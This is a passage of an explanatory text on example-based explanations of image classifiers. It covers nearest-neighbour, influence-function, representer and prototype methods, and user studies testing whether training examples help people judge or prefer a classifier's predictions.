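To find nearest neighbours, a program compares the picture's feature vector $h$ with the feature vector $h_i$ of every training image $i$. The two usual measures are Euclidean distance and cosine similarity:

$$d_i = \lVert h - h_i \rVert, \qquad \cos(h, h_i) = \frac{h \cdot h_i}{\lVert h \rVert\, \lVert h_i \rVert}$$

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two points. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors, not on their lengths. A third option, the dot product $h \cdot h_i$, is large when the angle is small and the vectors are long.

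These measures can select different images. Suppose a picture has the features (2, 1, 0), training image A has (4, 2, 1) and training image C has (1, 2, 0):

| Measure | Image A | Image C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance (lower is closer) | 2.45 | 1.41 | C |
| Cosine similarity (higher is closer) | 0.98 | 0.80 | A |
| Dot product (higher is closer) | 10 | 4 | A |

If the first feature responds to snow and the second to fur, the picture has twice as much "snow" as "fur". Image A has the same ratio at double the strength, while fur dominates in image C. With the same network and picture, someone who saw A might suspect that the classifier relies on snow, while someone who saw C probably would not.

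The dot product can also favour training images with long feature vectors. A training image with the features (0, 12, 5) would score 12, more than A or C, although its cosine similarity to the picture is only 0.41. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) found in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* that several measures of this kind kept selecting the same few training images with very long vectors, whatever the class of the test image.

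### The choice of layer

The feature vector usually comes from the last layer before the scores, since the scores depend directly on it. Comparing raw pixels would ignore the classifier, and comparing earlier layers puts more weight on edges and textures.

Hanawa and colleagues measured how often the nearest training image had the label that the classifier predicted. They used a small convolutional network and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With Euclidean distance, the share was 26% for raw pixels, 75% for the last hidden layer and 61% for all hidden layers joined into one vector. For handwritten digits, raw pixels alone reached 93%, presumably because two sevens usually overlap on the page, unlike two photographs of dogs. Finding matching neighbours for digits is therefore weak evidence that a method makes much use of the network.

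### Twin systems

A feature can be large and still have no effect on the label if its weight in the final layer is zero. Plain nearest neighbours count it anyway. Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, therefore compare contributions instead of features. The contribution of feature $k$ to the score for the predicted label $c$ is

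$$q_k = w_{ck}\, h_k$$

The method is called COLE, for "contributions oriented local explanations". If several layers lie between the feature vector and the scores, no single weight $w_{ck}$ exists, so COLE estimates the contributions with an attribution method such as DeepLIFT.

In the example above, suppose all three images have the same predicted label, with weights of 1, 0 and 2. The contributions are then (2, 0, 0) for the picture, (4, 0, 2) for A and (1, 0, 0) for C. Cosine similarity to the picture is now higher for C (1.00) than for A (0.89), because the difference in fur no longer counts.

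A twin system pairs the network with a separate nearest-neighbour program that uses the same training data. The network makes the predictions, and the program uses the network's contributions to retrieve cases that explain them. For example, when a network misclassified a handwritten 6 as a 0, the program retrieved three training images of zeros that looked like sixes.

To test the pairing, Kenny and Keane had the twin predict labels as well and counted how often it agreed with the network. They had removed the training images that the network misclassified, to make the comparison cleaner. Over five tests on images, agreement averaged 85% with plain features and 99.6% with contributions. Some of this improvement is built in, because the contributions already use the weights of the label that the network predicted, so images with the same predicted label tend to end up close together. High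 agreement shows that the twin retrieves images with the predicted label, but it is weaker evidence that these are the most informative images with that label.

Users also have to make several choices within the method. *COLE*, a software version of the method from DEEL, has settings for the layer, the distance and the attribution method, so two people could run it on the same picture and get different examples.

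Kenny, Delaney and Keane extend the approach to parts of images. They retrieve the test picture's 50 nearest neighbours, find the picture's most important region, and search the neighbours' important regions for the most similar one. In one of their examples, a classifier had labelled a zebra "fence", and the matching regions were blue background and grass.

### Searching all labels or only the predicted one

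A search can cover the whole training set or only the images with the predicted label. In the restricted search, every example has the predicted label, even when the prediction is wrong. For the husky misread as a wolf, the search would return only wolves, so the viewer could learn only from how closely they resembled the picture. In a search of the whole set, the neighbours' labels are also informative. If three of the five nearest images are huskies, the viewer has reason to doubt the answer "wolf".

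The restriction can also determine which image is shown, whichever measure is used. If the classifier predicts "wolf" and only image C has that label, a restricted search over A and C has to show C, even though A has the higher cosine similarity.

Hanawa and colleagues think examples should have the same label as the prediction. They argue that calling a picture a cat because a similar picture was a dog sounds illogical, and that such explanations may lead users to ignore a classifier that is right. This argument is about plausibility, and hiding similar training images with different labels removes a useful warning for someone whose job is to catch errors.

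One compromise is to show a contrasting example from a rival class next to the matching ones. The usual choice is the nearest unlike neighbour, the closest training image whose label $y_i$ differs from the prediction $\hat{y}$:

$$i^* = \arg\min_{i:\ y_i \neq \hat{y}} \lVert h - h_i \rVert$$

For a handwritten 4, Kenny and Keane found that the nearest unlike neighbour was a 9. The comparison draws attention to the gap at the top of the 4, which a 9 doesn't have.

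Nugent and colleagues suggested another option, the a fortiori case, which has the predicted label but lies closer to the boundary with the rival class than the image or record being explained. They worked with blood alcohol data, where if a system judges that someone is over the limit after six drinks, a case of a similar person who was over the limit after five is better support than a case of one who had seven. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) also describes semi-factual images, which are synthetic copies of a picture, visibly changed but with the same label.

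### Similarity of loss gradients

Nearest neighbours show what is similar in the trained network's features, but they don't take account of how training changed the weights. Gradient similarity does. Training works by reducing the loss $L$, a number that measures how badly the classifier's scores fit an image's label. For each image, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights $\theta$ gives the direction in which the weights would have to move to increase the loss fastest, and training moves them the opposite way. Gradient similarity is the cosine between two such gradients:

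$$R_i = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(x, \hat{y}),\ \nabla_\theta L(x_i, y_i)\big)$$

The test picture's true label is unknown, so the formula uses the predicted one. A high value means a small training step on image $i$ would also raise the classifier's confidence in its predicted label for $x$.

For a final layer without the constant $b$, the formula splits into two factors, as Hanawa and colleagues show:

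$$R_i = \cos(r, r_i)\,\cos(h, h_i)$$

Here $r$ lists the classifier's error for each label, which is the probability it gives that label, minus 1 if the label is correct. With only two labels, the first factor is 1 if the images have the same label and −1 if they don't. In the example, image A scores 0.98 if it has the predicted label and −0.98 if it has the other one. Gradient similarity therefore favours images with the predicted label without excluding the rest. In the CIFAR-10 test, it selected an image with the predicted label 99% of the time, compared with 78% for cosine similarity between features.

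### Influence functions

A more direct approach is to ask how the output would change if a given training image had been left out. Retraining the network once for every image would answer this, but it would take an enormous amount of computation. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted a technique from statistics to estimate the answer without retraining.

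At the end of training, the gradients of all $n$ training images balance, so their average is zero. Taking out image $i$ upsets the balance by $1/n$ of its gradient, and the weights shift until the rest balance again. The size of the shift depends on how sharply the average loss curves, which the Hessian matrix $H$ of second derivatives describes. The resulting change in the loss on the test picture is approximately

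$$\Delta L_i \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla_\theta L(x, y)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(x_i, y_i)$$

A positive value means that removing the image would increase the loss, so the image was helpful.

A model with one weight shows how the approximation works. Fitting a single number to the values 1, 2 and 6 by least squares gives their average, 3. The formula predicts that removing the 6 will lower the result by 1, but the true drop is 1.5. With $n$ values, the estimate is $(n-1)/n$ times the true change, so the error hardly matters for a large training set.

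The main difficulty for a real network is the size of $H$, which would have about 600 trillion entries for a network with 25 million weights. Koh and Liang avoid building it by directly approximating the product of $H^{-1}$ and a gradient. They also assume that training has reached a minimum, which is often untrue of deep networks. They compared their estimates with the results of actual retraining, using a convolutional network with 2,616 weights that had not finished training. The correlation was 0.86 for the 100 most influential images, which is encouraging, but the network was tiny.

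Influential training images don't have to look like the test picture. Koh and Liang trained the last layer of a large network on 900 images of dogs and 900 of fish, and some of the images that most helped it recognise a fish were of dogs that looked nothing like the fish. In a simpler model of handwritten digits, some sevens made it harder to recognise another seven. These results make sense as answers to the question about removal, since a picture of a dog can help a model distinguish fish from other things. But a user shown a dog as the reason for the label "fish" would probably think the system was broken.

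### Representer points

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, divide the score itself among the training images. Their method requires a final layer trained with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights. When training has converged, the penalty exactly balances the pull of the training images, so each label's list of weights is a weighted sum of their feature vectors. The score for label $c$ is then

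$$s_c = \sum_i \alpha_{ic}\; h_i \cdot h, \qquad \alpha_{ic} = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\,\frac{\partial L(x_i, y_i)}{\partial s_c}$$

For the usual classification loss, $\alpha_{ic}$ is proportional to $1 - p_c$ if image $i$ has label $c$, and to $-p_c$ if it doesn't, where $p_c$ is the probability the classifier assigns to label $c$ for that image. Images that the classifier fits poorly therefore count for more. Suppose A and C both have the predicted label, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.90. Up to a common factor, A contributes 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 to the score and C contributes 0.10 × 4 = 0.4. C is now the better explanation, although its dot product with the picture is much smaller.

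Images with negative values lower the score, and they are often look-alikes from other classes. Yeh and colleagues used them to investigate a network that misclassified 15 of 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. The same four training images were among the strongest negative ones for all 12. Each showed antelopes next to another animal, such as a zebra or an elephant, but was labeled only as the other animal. The network had apparently learned to lower its "antelope" score for such scenes, a problem that a search for similar antelopes would not have found.

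Representer points are also much faster. For one CIFAR-10 picture, influence functions took 267 seconds on average, while representer values took 0.1 seconds after a one-time preparation of 7 seconds. Influence functions need repeated products with the Hessian, and these alone took longer than the whole representer calculation. However, representer points depend only on the final layer and its features, whereas influence functions can cover the whole network, as *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes. If the original training didn't include the penalty, the user must also fit a new final layer that imitates the old one. A representer value also doesn't predict what would happen if its image were removed from the training set, because retraining would change the values of all the other images.

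### Prototypes and criticisms

Unlike the scores so far, which all depend on a particular test picture, prototypes are typical examples that summarise a whole dataset or class. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) argue in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* that prototypes alone give too simple an impression, so they add "criticisms", images that the prototypes represent badly.

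Their method, MMD-critic, starts from a kernel $k$, a measure of similarity between two images. It chooses $m$ prototypes $p_j$ whose distribution is as close as possible to that of the $n$ training images, by minimising the squared maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, x_j) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, p_j) + \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(p_i, p_j)$$

The middle term rewards prototypes that resemble many training images, and the last term penalises prototypes that resemble each other. The criticisms are the remaining images for which the following difference is furthest from zero, with an extra term to keep them varied:

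$$w(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i k(x, x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_j k(x, p_j)$$

Suppose a dataset has nine photographs of wolves in snow and one of a wolf on grass. The similarity is 1 between a photograph and itself, 0.8 between two different snow photographs, and 0 between snow and grass. With a single prototype, a snow photograph gives a discrepancy of 0.20 and the grass photograph gives 1.48, so the method chooses a snow photograph. The value of $w$ is then 0.10 for the grass photograph and −0.06 for each remaining snow photograph, so the grass photograph becomes the criticism. From the two images, a viewer can see that wolves in this dataset usually but not always stand in snow.

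Kim and colleagues report that, in a pilot study, prototypes and criticisms helped people understand and reason about data. But the method can select these images without using the classifier. If its kernel compares pixels, it would select the same images for any network trained on the data. The images provide information about a classifier only if the kernel uses that classifier's feature vectors, or if the classifier is itself a prototype network, such as ProtoPNet.

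## The 2020 survey in which most people preferred examples

For *How Can I Explain This to You?* (2020), Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues asked 455 people to compare explanations of neural networks two at a time and pick the better one. For photographs, people picked similar training images in 89.6% of the comparisons that included them, while no other method exceeded 50.8%. Because the survey let people decide for themselves what "better" meant, the result is strong evidence about preference but weak evidence about the other standards.

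### How the survey worked

The participants earned $15 an hour on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Jeyakumar and colleagues ran separate surveys on four kinds of data: photographs, tweets, recordings of single spoken words, and electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. They trained a convolutional network for each. The image network classified CIFAR-10 photographs, which are only 32 by 32 pixels. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 87.8%.

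Each question showed a random test item, the network's label for it, and explanations from two randomly chosen methods. In the image survey, each person answered 15 questions. The six methods were Grad-CAM++, saliency maps, LIME, Anchor, a gradient-based version of SHAP, and nearest training images. All but the last work by marking or masking parts of the test picture.

Jeyakumar and colleagues wrote a program called ExMatchina to find the nearest images. It searches the whole training set, regardless of label, and selects the images whose activations at the last convolutional layer have the highest cosine similarity to those of the test picture. In the paper's illustration, a picture of a ship comes with three training images, each captioned "ship".

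The instructions for *ExMatchina* recommend the layer just after the last convolution, whose output includes every cell of every activation map. ResNet-50's feature vector contains only each map's average. Suppose a map has two cells, and a ship activates the left cell in one photograph and the right cell in another. The cell values are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their cosine similarity is 0, even though both averages are 0.5. ExMatchina therefore tends to choose training images with the object in the same place as in the test picture, which may be why its neighbours usually matched that picture in position, orientation and size.

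Jeyakumar and colleagues discarded answers from anyone who finished faster than a person could read the questions. They also asked whether participants agreed with the network's label for each item, and dropped people who failed 20% of these checks. Few lay people can read an ECG, so the ECG survey showed the correct label and asked only whether the network was right. After filtering, 4,970 comparisons remained. The checks are evidence that participants paid attention to the items, but not that they understood the explanations.

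### How to read the results

The table gives the percentage of each method's comparisons that it won.

| Method | Images | Text | Audio | ECG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest training examples | 89.6 | 43.7 | 70.9 | 84.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 50.8 | – | 48.1 | 42.0 |
| LIME | 47.7 | 70.4 | – | – |
| Saliency maps | 39.4 | – | 46.1 | 40.4 |
| Anchor | 38.9 | 25.8 | – | – |
| SHAP | 33.7 | 59.9 | 34.7 | 32.8 |

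Jeyakumar and colleagues left out combinations of method and data type where the method doesn't transfer easily, to avoid showing it at its worst.

Every comparison has one winner and one loser, so the rates in each column must average 50% if all the methods appear equally often. One dominant method therefore lowers the rates of all the others. Grad-CAM++'s 50.8% looks like a coin toss, but a fifth of its comparisons were against training examples, which nearly always won. If it won 10.4% of those, the average for opponents of examples, its win rate $x$ against the other four methods follows from

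$$\frac{10.4 + 4x}{5} = 50.8$$

This gives $x \approx 61\%$. The same calculation gives about 57% for LIME, 47% for saliency maps, 46% for Anchor and 40% for SHAP.

These are estimates, because the table doesn't break the results down by opponent. If Grad-CAM++ never beat the examples, it won 63.5% of its comparisons with the other overlays. If every loss by the examples was to Grad-CAM++, it won 50.5% of them.

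The order of the overlays is less certain. Grad-CAM++ and LIME each have a margin of error of 4.5 points, so the 3.1-point gap between them could be due to chance. Margins of this size imply that the image survey had roughly 1,500 comparisons, from about 100 of the 455 people. The margins appear to treat every answer as independent, although each person gave up to 15, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger. It would have to be many times larger to cast doubt on the examples' 39-point lead.

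Text was the exception, with LIME winning 70.4% of its comparisons and training examples coming third of four with 43.7%. Comparing percentages between columns is risky, because each method faced different opponents. SHAP, for example, won 59.9% for text and 33.7% for images, partly because it faced a dominant rival only in the image survey. The drop for training examples is harder to explain this way, because they lost more text comparisons than they won.

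### Why people may have preferred examples

Jeyakumar and colleagues suggest that overlays often conflict with what people expect. For a photograph of an aeroplane, a heatmap may mark the sky as the most important region, when a person would want it to mark the aeroplane. The overlays sometimes marked silence or background noise in the audio survey, and the flat stretches between heartbeats in the ECG survey.

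The heatmap that highlights the sky may be correct, since a network can learn to use the sky much as the wolf classifier used snow. Jeyakumar and colleagues acknowledge the irony that people like overlays less because they show which parts of the image most affect the model's output.

The nearest training images, in contrast, usually showed the predicted class in a similar pose, and Jeyakumar and colleagues found few that were clearly dissimilar. With tweets, the nearest examples could seem unrelated to the text, which probably explains much of their poor result. LIME also suits text better than images, because text is already divided into words, while an image first has to be cut into superpixels. It displayed the words with their positive or negative sentiment, which usually matched what people would expect.

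In both cases, then, the preferred explanation was the one that agreed with human intuition. This is plausible, but Jeyakumar and colleagues offer it as an interpretation and did not test it separately. They also warn that their results show only which methods appeal most to people who may know nothing about machine learning, not that any method is inherently superior.

### Testing the reviewers' objections

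NeurIPS accepted *How Can I Explain This to You?* (2020) and published the reviews. According to the meta-review, three reviewers thought the study interesting enough to publish even as a first step, while one objected that it did not deal with the difficulty of defining the problem.

The most basic objection in the NeurIPS reviews of *How Can I Explain This to You?* (2020) is that the survey never defined "better". One reviewer argued that it measured which explanations people agree with most, and that this was little help in making decisions in real applications. Another wanted participants to guess whether the classifier was right, and to compare them with a control group that saw no explanation.

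A later study of surgeons supports this objection. Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, showed 47 neurosurgeons a still from a pituitary operation on which an AI system had outlined the anatomy. The surgeons saw five possible additions to the outlines:

- a percentage for how certain the system was about each structure
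- a map of the same certainty
- a saliency map
- a score for how similar the scene was to the training data
- two nearest neighbours from the training data

The surgeons rated each addition on satisfaction, accuracy, detail, understanding and usefulness. Nearest neighbours averaged 3.68 and saliency maps 3.62, a negligible difference. When the surgeons ranked the displays by preference, saliency maps seem to have come out ahead of neighbours, although this gap could be due to chance (p = 0.069). Neighbours ranked no higher than the plain outlines with no explanation. Both displays of certainty clearly beat neighbours in both the ratings and the ranking. So the wording of the question can change the order, and a survey that compares only heatmaps and examples can miss something that people like more than either.

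People can also misjudge their own understanding when they rate explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies with clinicians. In one of the better studies, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood the explanations. Popular explanations can still be useful. In a mushroom-picking experiment, *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (2024), nearest neighbours improved people's decisions more than Grad-CAM did. The 2020 survey could not have established this because it measured preferences, not decisions.

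Two reviewers doubted that lay people were suitable judges, especially of ECGs. The objection is strong for ECGs, where participants could match the shapes of two curves without knowing what either meant, but weaker for CIFAR-10, since anyone can recognise a ship. Lay people were also a sensible choice given the survey's stated aim of learning what lay people like.

The results may not carry over to experts. In Khan and colleagues' study, the surgeons had no particular liking for neighbours. Another small study, *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, asked five gastroenterologists for their favourite type of explanation. Three named Grad-CAM, alone or with other methods, one chose a display of prototypes and concepts, and one wanted no explanation. Five people are too few to rank the methods, but they did not share the near-unanimous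 preference for examples found in 2020.

Ud Din and colleagues are more favourable to examples. They found that heatmaps often improved clinicians' opinions of a system without improving their diagnoses, while example-based explanations had the most consistently positive results. But in five of the ten uses of example-based methods they list, the examples were counterfactual images, which are quite unlike ExMatchina's training images. The strongest of these studies tested 118 people who were not medical experts. They also judged about 60% of the studies in their review to be at high risk of bias. The review is a reason to keep testing examples with experts, but it does not confirm the 2020 result.

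Another reviewer asked whether SHAP would have done better at a higher resolution, or heatmaps with fewer colours. Jeyakumar and colleagues used each toolkit's own display if it had one and designed the rest themselves, so people were judging the method and the graphic design together. Later studies suggest that design matters. In *ShapBPT* (2026), 20 people ranked four kinds of heatmap without knowing which method had produced each, and said they based their preference on clear and crisp presentation. Some of the doctors in *Visual explanations for polyp detection* disliked the colours and found the superpixels unpleasant to look at.

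One remedy is to use mock-ups, as *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) did for heatmaps, concepts and prototypes of birds. Mock-ups let researchers control the presentation, but they replace the method's real output with an idealised version. Khan and colleagues also used them, so their surgeons judged the idea of a nearest neighbour rather than the quality of any retrieval program. Better graphics might well have narrowed the gap in 2020, but it's hard to believe they would have closed it, since all five overlays lost heavily to the examples despite looking quite different from one another.

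The choice of pictures is a more serious problem, because CIFAR-10 probably favours examples. It has 5,000 training images for each of its ten classes, so a close match is usually available, while a coarse heatmap on a 32-by-32-pixel picture has little detail to mark. Larger and more varied photographs would give heatmaps more to show and make good matches rarer. The 2020 survey doesn't show how much of the examples' lead would remain with such photographs. A reviewer wanted results for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which have many more classes.

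The same reviewer suspected that neighbours had an unfair advantage. If a network recognises aeroplanes by the sky, a heatmap shows this, while the nearest training images just show more aeroplanes in the sky. A viewer can approve of them without noticing that they share the sky. Researchers could make the comparison fairer by marking the important regions in the neighbours too, as in the feature-highlighting method of Kenny, Delaney and Keane. This would not establish whether the neighbours themselves reflect what the classifier used.

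A reviewer expected orders of magnitude more than 5,000 comparisons. More data would have settled whether Grad-CAM++ or LIME ranked higher, but the main result was already far outside the margin of error. A larger sample would not have fixed the survey's main weaknesses, which are the vague question and the choice of pictures.

### Prototypes for existing classifiers

Newer methods show parts of training images instead of whole neighbours. *EPIC* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2025) does this for a classifier that is already trained. For each activation map in the last layer, it finds the five training images that activate the map most strongly and draws a box around the relevant part of each. To explain a prediction, it shows the images for the maps that contributed most to the label.

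In an ordinary network, the five images for one map often have little in common, because the network spreads each visual feature over several maps. EPIC therefore recombines the maps with a matrix $U$. It looks for a $U$ that gives high purity, which means that at the place where one map peaks, the others are close to zero. If $z$ is the list of all map values at the peak of map $k$, then

$$\text{purity} = \frac{z_k}{\lVert z \rVert}$$

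Suppose two maps have the values 3 and 4 at this place. The purity of the second map is 4/5 = 0.8. A rotation can turn the values into 0 and 5, which raises the purity to 1. EPIC applies the inverse of $U$ to the final weights to keep the classifier's scores the same. With original weights of 1 and 2, this place contributes 3 + 8 = 11. After the rotation, the weights are −0.4 and 2.2, and the contribution is still 5 × 2.2 = 11.

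Borycki and colleagues tested EPIC with 60 people on ImageNet and 60 on photographs of birds, but did not ask which explanations participants preferred. In one test, participants saw a picture with its explanation and judged whether the classifier was right. On ImageNet, they recognised 63.7% of correct predictions and 44.7% of incorrect ones. The paper lists 70.8% and 44.8% for Grad-CAM, so prototypes brought no visible advantage. This comparison is loose because the Grad-CAM figures come from earlier work with other participants.

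In the other test, participants saw explanations for the classifier's two highest-scoring labels and had to guess which one it had chosen. They were right 56.8% of the time on ImageNet and 55.0% on birds, where random guessing would give 50%. These prototypes evidently helped people identify the classifier's choice, but only slightly.

### The problem of showing training images

Example-based explanations require someone to store the training images, or a similar collection, and show some of them to users, which Jeyakumar and colleagues warn can expose personal information. A hospital that explains one patient's scan with the scans of three others is disclosing medical data, and removing the names may not be enough if a face or a rare condition identifies someone. Heatmaps largely avoid this risk. LIME and Anchor, for example, need only the new picture and the classifier's outputs.

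Even when privacy isn't a concern, ExMatchina needs access to the training set to search for examples. A company that buys a trained classifier may receive the model file without that data. To address privacy, Jeyakumar and colleagues suggest anonymising the examples with differential privacy, a family of techniques that add noise to limit what anyone can learn about an individual. They note that this could make the explanations worse, but they did not measure by how much.

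*ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) replaces the training images with synthetic ones. It first prompts an image generator with the classifier's labels, such as "tortoise". It then adjusts the numerical form of these prompts until the generated images activate one map strongly and the others weakly, using the same purity measure as EPIC. The generator's weights stay fixed, and the method doesn't use the classifier's training set.

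In their user study, people compared ProDG with EPIC and with InfoDisent, an earlier prototype method that modifies the classifier's final stage. On a scale where 1 is best, ProDG had an average rank of 1.85, ahead of InfoDisent at 1.95 and EPIC at 2.20. People therefore seem to have liked generated images at least as much as real ones. But the reported significance tests are inconsistent. The 0.10 gap between ProDG and InfoDisent was reported as significant, while the 0.35 gap between ProDG and EPIC was not. The test applies the same threshold to every pair, so these results cannot both be right. The study also included no heatmaps, so it does not show whether people would still prefer examples to overlays.

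The ProDG paper also reports that users identified the right explanation 73% of the time on ImageNet, compared with 57% for EPIC. But ProDG's users had an easier task, because they chose between prototypes for strongly activated classes and prototypes for random classes, while EPIC's users had to distinguish between the classifier's top two labels.

Synthetic examples lack some advantages of real training images as explanations. A neighbouring training image is evidence of what the classifier learned from, and it can reveal a wrong label or a biased collection. By contrast, a generated image shows only what activates the network now, and it also depends on what the generator can produce. Borycki and colleagues acknowledge that specialised fields would need a specialised generator. A generator for rare medical scans would need training on similar scans, which could again require access to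 private data.

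## Whether examples help people catch errors on ImageNet and dog breeds

One reviewer of the 2020 preference survey wanted participants to guess whether the classifier was right, instead of choosing the explanation they preferred. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, ran this kind of experiment with 320 lay people and 11 machine-learning experts. Seeing similar training images made lay people slightly better at judging whether labels for everyday objects were correct. With dog breeds, the images mostly made people more likely to accept the classifier's answer, whether or not it was correct.

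### How the experiment worked

The classifier, ResNet-34, is a smaller relative of ResNet-50 and labels 73.31% of ImageNet pictures correctly. Nguyen and colleagues ran a separate, harder experiment on the 120 dog breeds among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Each participant judged 30 test pictures. For each one, they saw the classifier's label and its confidence (the probability it gives that label), and said whether the label was correct.

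Participants in one group saw only this confidence score. Each of the other four groups also saw one kind of explanation:

- a Grad-CAM heatmap
- an extremal perturbation heatmap
- a heatmap from PoolNet, a separate network that marks the most prominent object in a picture and makes no use of the classifier
- the three nearest neighbours from the predicted class, by Euclidean distance in the last convolutional layer

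The researchers also tried plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP in a pilot study but dropped them because the heatmaps were too noisy to be useful.

Before every question, all participants saw a short definition of the predicted class and three random training images of it, which gave people who didn't know a class, such as lorikeet, a chance to answer. Any advantage of the nearest neighbours is therefore over random examples of the class, not over having no examples.

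Each experiment used 450 pictures. The classifier labeled 150 correctly and 150 incorrectly. The other 150 were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered very slightly to make the classifier fail. Two thirds of the labels were wrong, so someone who rejected every label would have scored 66.7%.

### Results on the mixed set of pictures

The table gives the average percentage of correct judgements.

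| Help shown | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.85 | 56.67 |
| PoolNet (ignores the classifier) | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.08 | 57.20 |

On ImageNet, people shown nearest neighbours did best, and their lead over the Grad-CAM and PoolNet groups was statistically significant. Nguyen and colleagues don't report a significant lead over confidence alone. That lead was 3.6 points, about twice its standard error with groups of 34 and 30 people, so it is borderline. None of the heatmaps helped people much beyond the confidence score.

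On dog breeds, people shown neighbours or extremal perturbation did significantly worse than people shown only the confidence score. All five groups scored below the 66.7% they would have got by always answering no. Participants said they already knew the class for 79% of the ImageNet pictures but only 43% of the dog pictures.

PoolNet's heatmaps contain no information about the classifier, yet people using them did about as well as people using Grad-CAM. With adversarial pictures excluded, PoolNet users caught 46% of the classifier's errors on dogs, compared with 39% for Grad-CAM users and 42% for people who saw only the confidence score. Nguyen and colleagues think this happened because PoolNet often marked the whole dog or something irrelevant, which made people distrust the label. This is a real example of an unfaithful explanation improving decisions, which Jacovi and Goldberg had imagined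 with their highlighted punctuation.

Results on the adversarial pictures followed the same pattern as on the full set. On ImageNet, people shown neighbours correctly rejected 75.07% of the labels for these pictures, about four percentage points more than people shown only the confidence score. On dogs, the confidence score alone worked best, and every explanation tended to make people agree with the wrong label.

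The experts, who were doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, judged only ImageNet pictures. The six who saw neighbours averaged 76.67%, and the five who saw Grad-CAM averaged 68.00%. This agrees with the lay results, but the difference could be due to chance because there were so few people. The experts with neighbours did only slightly better than lay people with neighbours, so knowing how the method worked seems to have helped little.

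### Why the dog result reverses at natural frequencies

The researchers deliberately chose many difficult pictures. They divided the unaltered ones into six equal groups by whether the classifier was right and how well its confidence matched that result. "Easy" pictures are those where the classifier was right with a confidence of at least 0.8 or wrong with a confidence below 0.3. "Hard" pictures are those where it was right with a confidence below 0.3 or wrong with a confidence of at least 0.8. "Medium" pictures have a confidence between 0.4 and 0.6. The table shows how often people judged the dog pictures correctly.

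| Dog pictures | Confidence only | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, label right | 86.67 | 97.46 |
| Easy, label wrong | 66.96 | 56.00 |
| Medium, label right | 74.07 | 76.92 |
| Medium, label wrong | 32.77 | 24.55 |
| Hard, label right | 64.41 | 60.42 |
| Hard, label wrong | 25.86 | 18.75 |

Neighbours made people worse at spotting wrong labels at every level of difficulty. Their one large benefit was on easy pictures with the right label. These made up a sixth of the unaltered pictures in the experiment, but they make up 70.93% of dog pictures at natural frequencies. To estimate accuracy in ordinary use, Nguyen and colleagues weighted the accuracy $a_g$ in each group by that group's natural share $r_g$:

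$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_g r_g\, a_g$$

The resulting accuracy on dogs is 82.88% with neighbours and 76.45% with confidence alone. The easy, correctly labelled pictures contribute 0.7093 × (97.46 − 86.67) = 7.7 points to this difference, more than the whole 6.4-point gap. So neighbours raised accuracy entirely because people accepted more correct labels. Someone trying to catch errors would have done better without neighbours.

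Nguyen and colleagues also compare the 82.88% for people with neighbours with 81.14% for the classifier alone, using a rule that accepts every label with a confidence of at least 0.50. This comparison puts the rule at a disadvantage because they tested it on all the dog pictures, while the estimates for people leave out the roughly one fifth with a confidence between 0.3 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.8. Of the remaining pictures, 74% are easy and 20% are medium. The rule gets every easy picture right by definition. If it also gets half of the medium ones right, it scores about 84%, slightly more than people with neighbours.

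The same correction for ImageNet raises the rule's score from 80.79% to about 84%. People still did better, scoring 84.79% with the confidence score, and the best heatmap raised this to 88.77%. Neighbours gave a similar gain of about four points, so their lead over heatmaps on the mixed set largely disappears at natural frequencies.

### When neighbours help and when they mislead

Neighbours help when they look visibly different from the mislabelled picture. In one case, the classifier mistook a bee eater for a lorikeet. The neighbours were lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bee eater didn't have, so people could see the error without knowing either species. People shown neighbours rejected 88.60% of the wrong labels on easy ImageNet pictures, compared with 78.64% for people shown only the confidence score.

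Examples can also help people accept a correct label that looks doubtful. In one picture, African hunting dogs were partly hidden and the classifier's confidence was low. The neighbours showed the same animals close up, and people accepted the label. A heatmap is less useful here because it usually just marks the main object, whether the label is right or wrong.

The method misleads users when breeds look alike. If the classifier labels an Eskimo dog "malamute", the method searches only images of malamutes and selects those that look most like the dog in the picture, so the examples seem to confirm the wrong label.

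Some apparent mistakes on ImageNet were reasonable. Nguyen and colleagues found that about 63% of the medium-difficulty pictures that people misjudged when they were shown neighbours had debatable official labels. In one, a spider is the most prominent object, but the official label is "spider web".

### Scores for marking the right object

Researchers often score a heatmap by how well it agrees with a box a person drew around the object. In the pointing game, a heatmap counts as a hit if its brightest point lies inside the box, usually with a small tolerance. A method's score is its share of hits.

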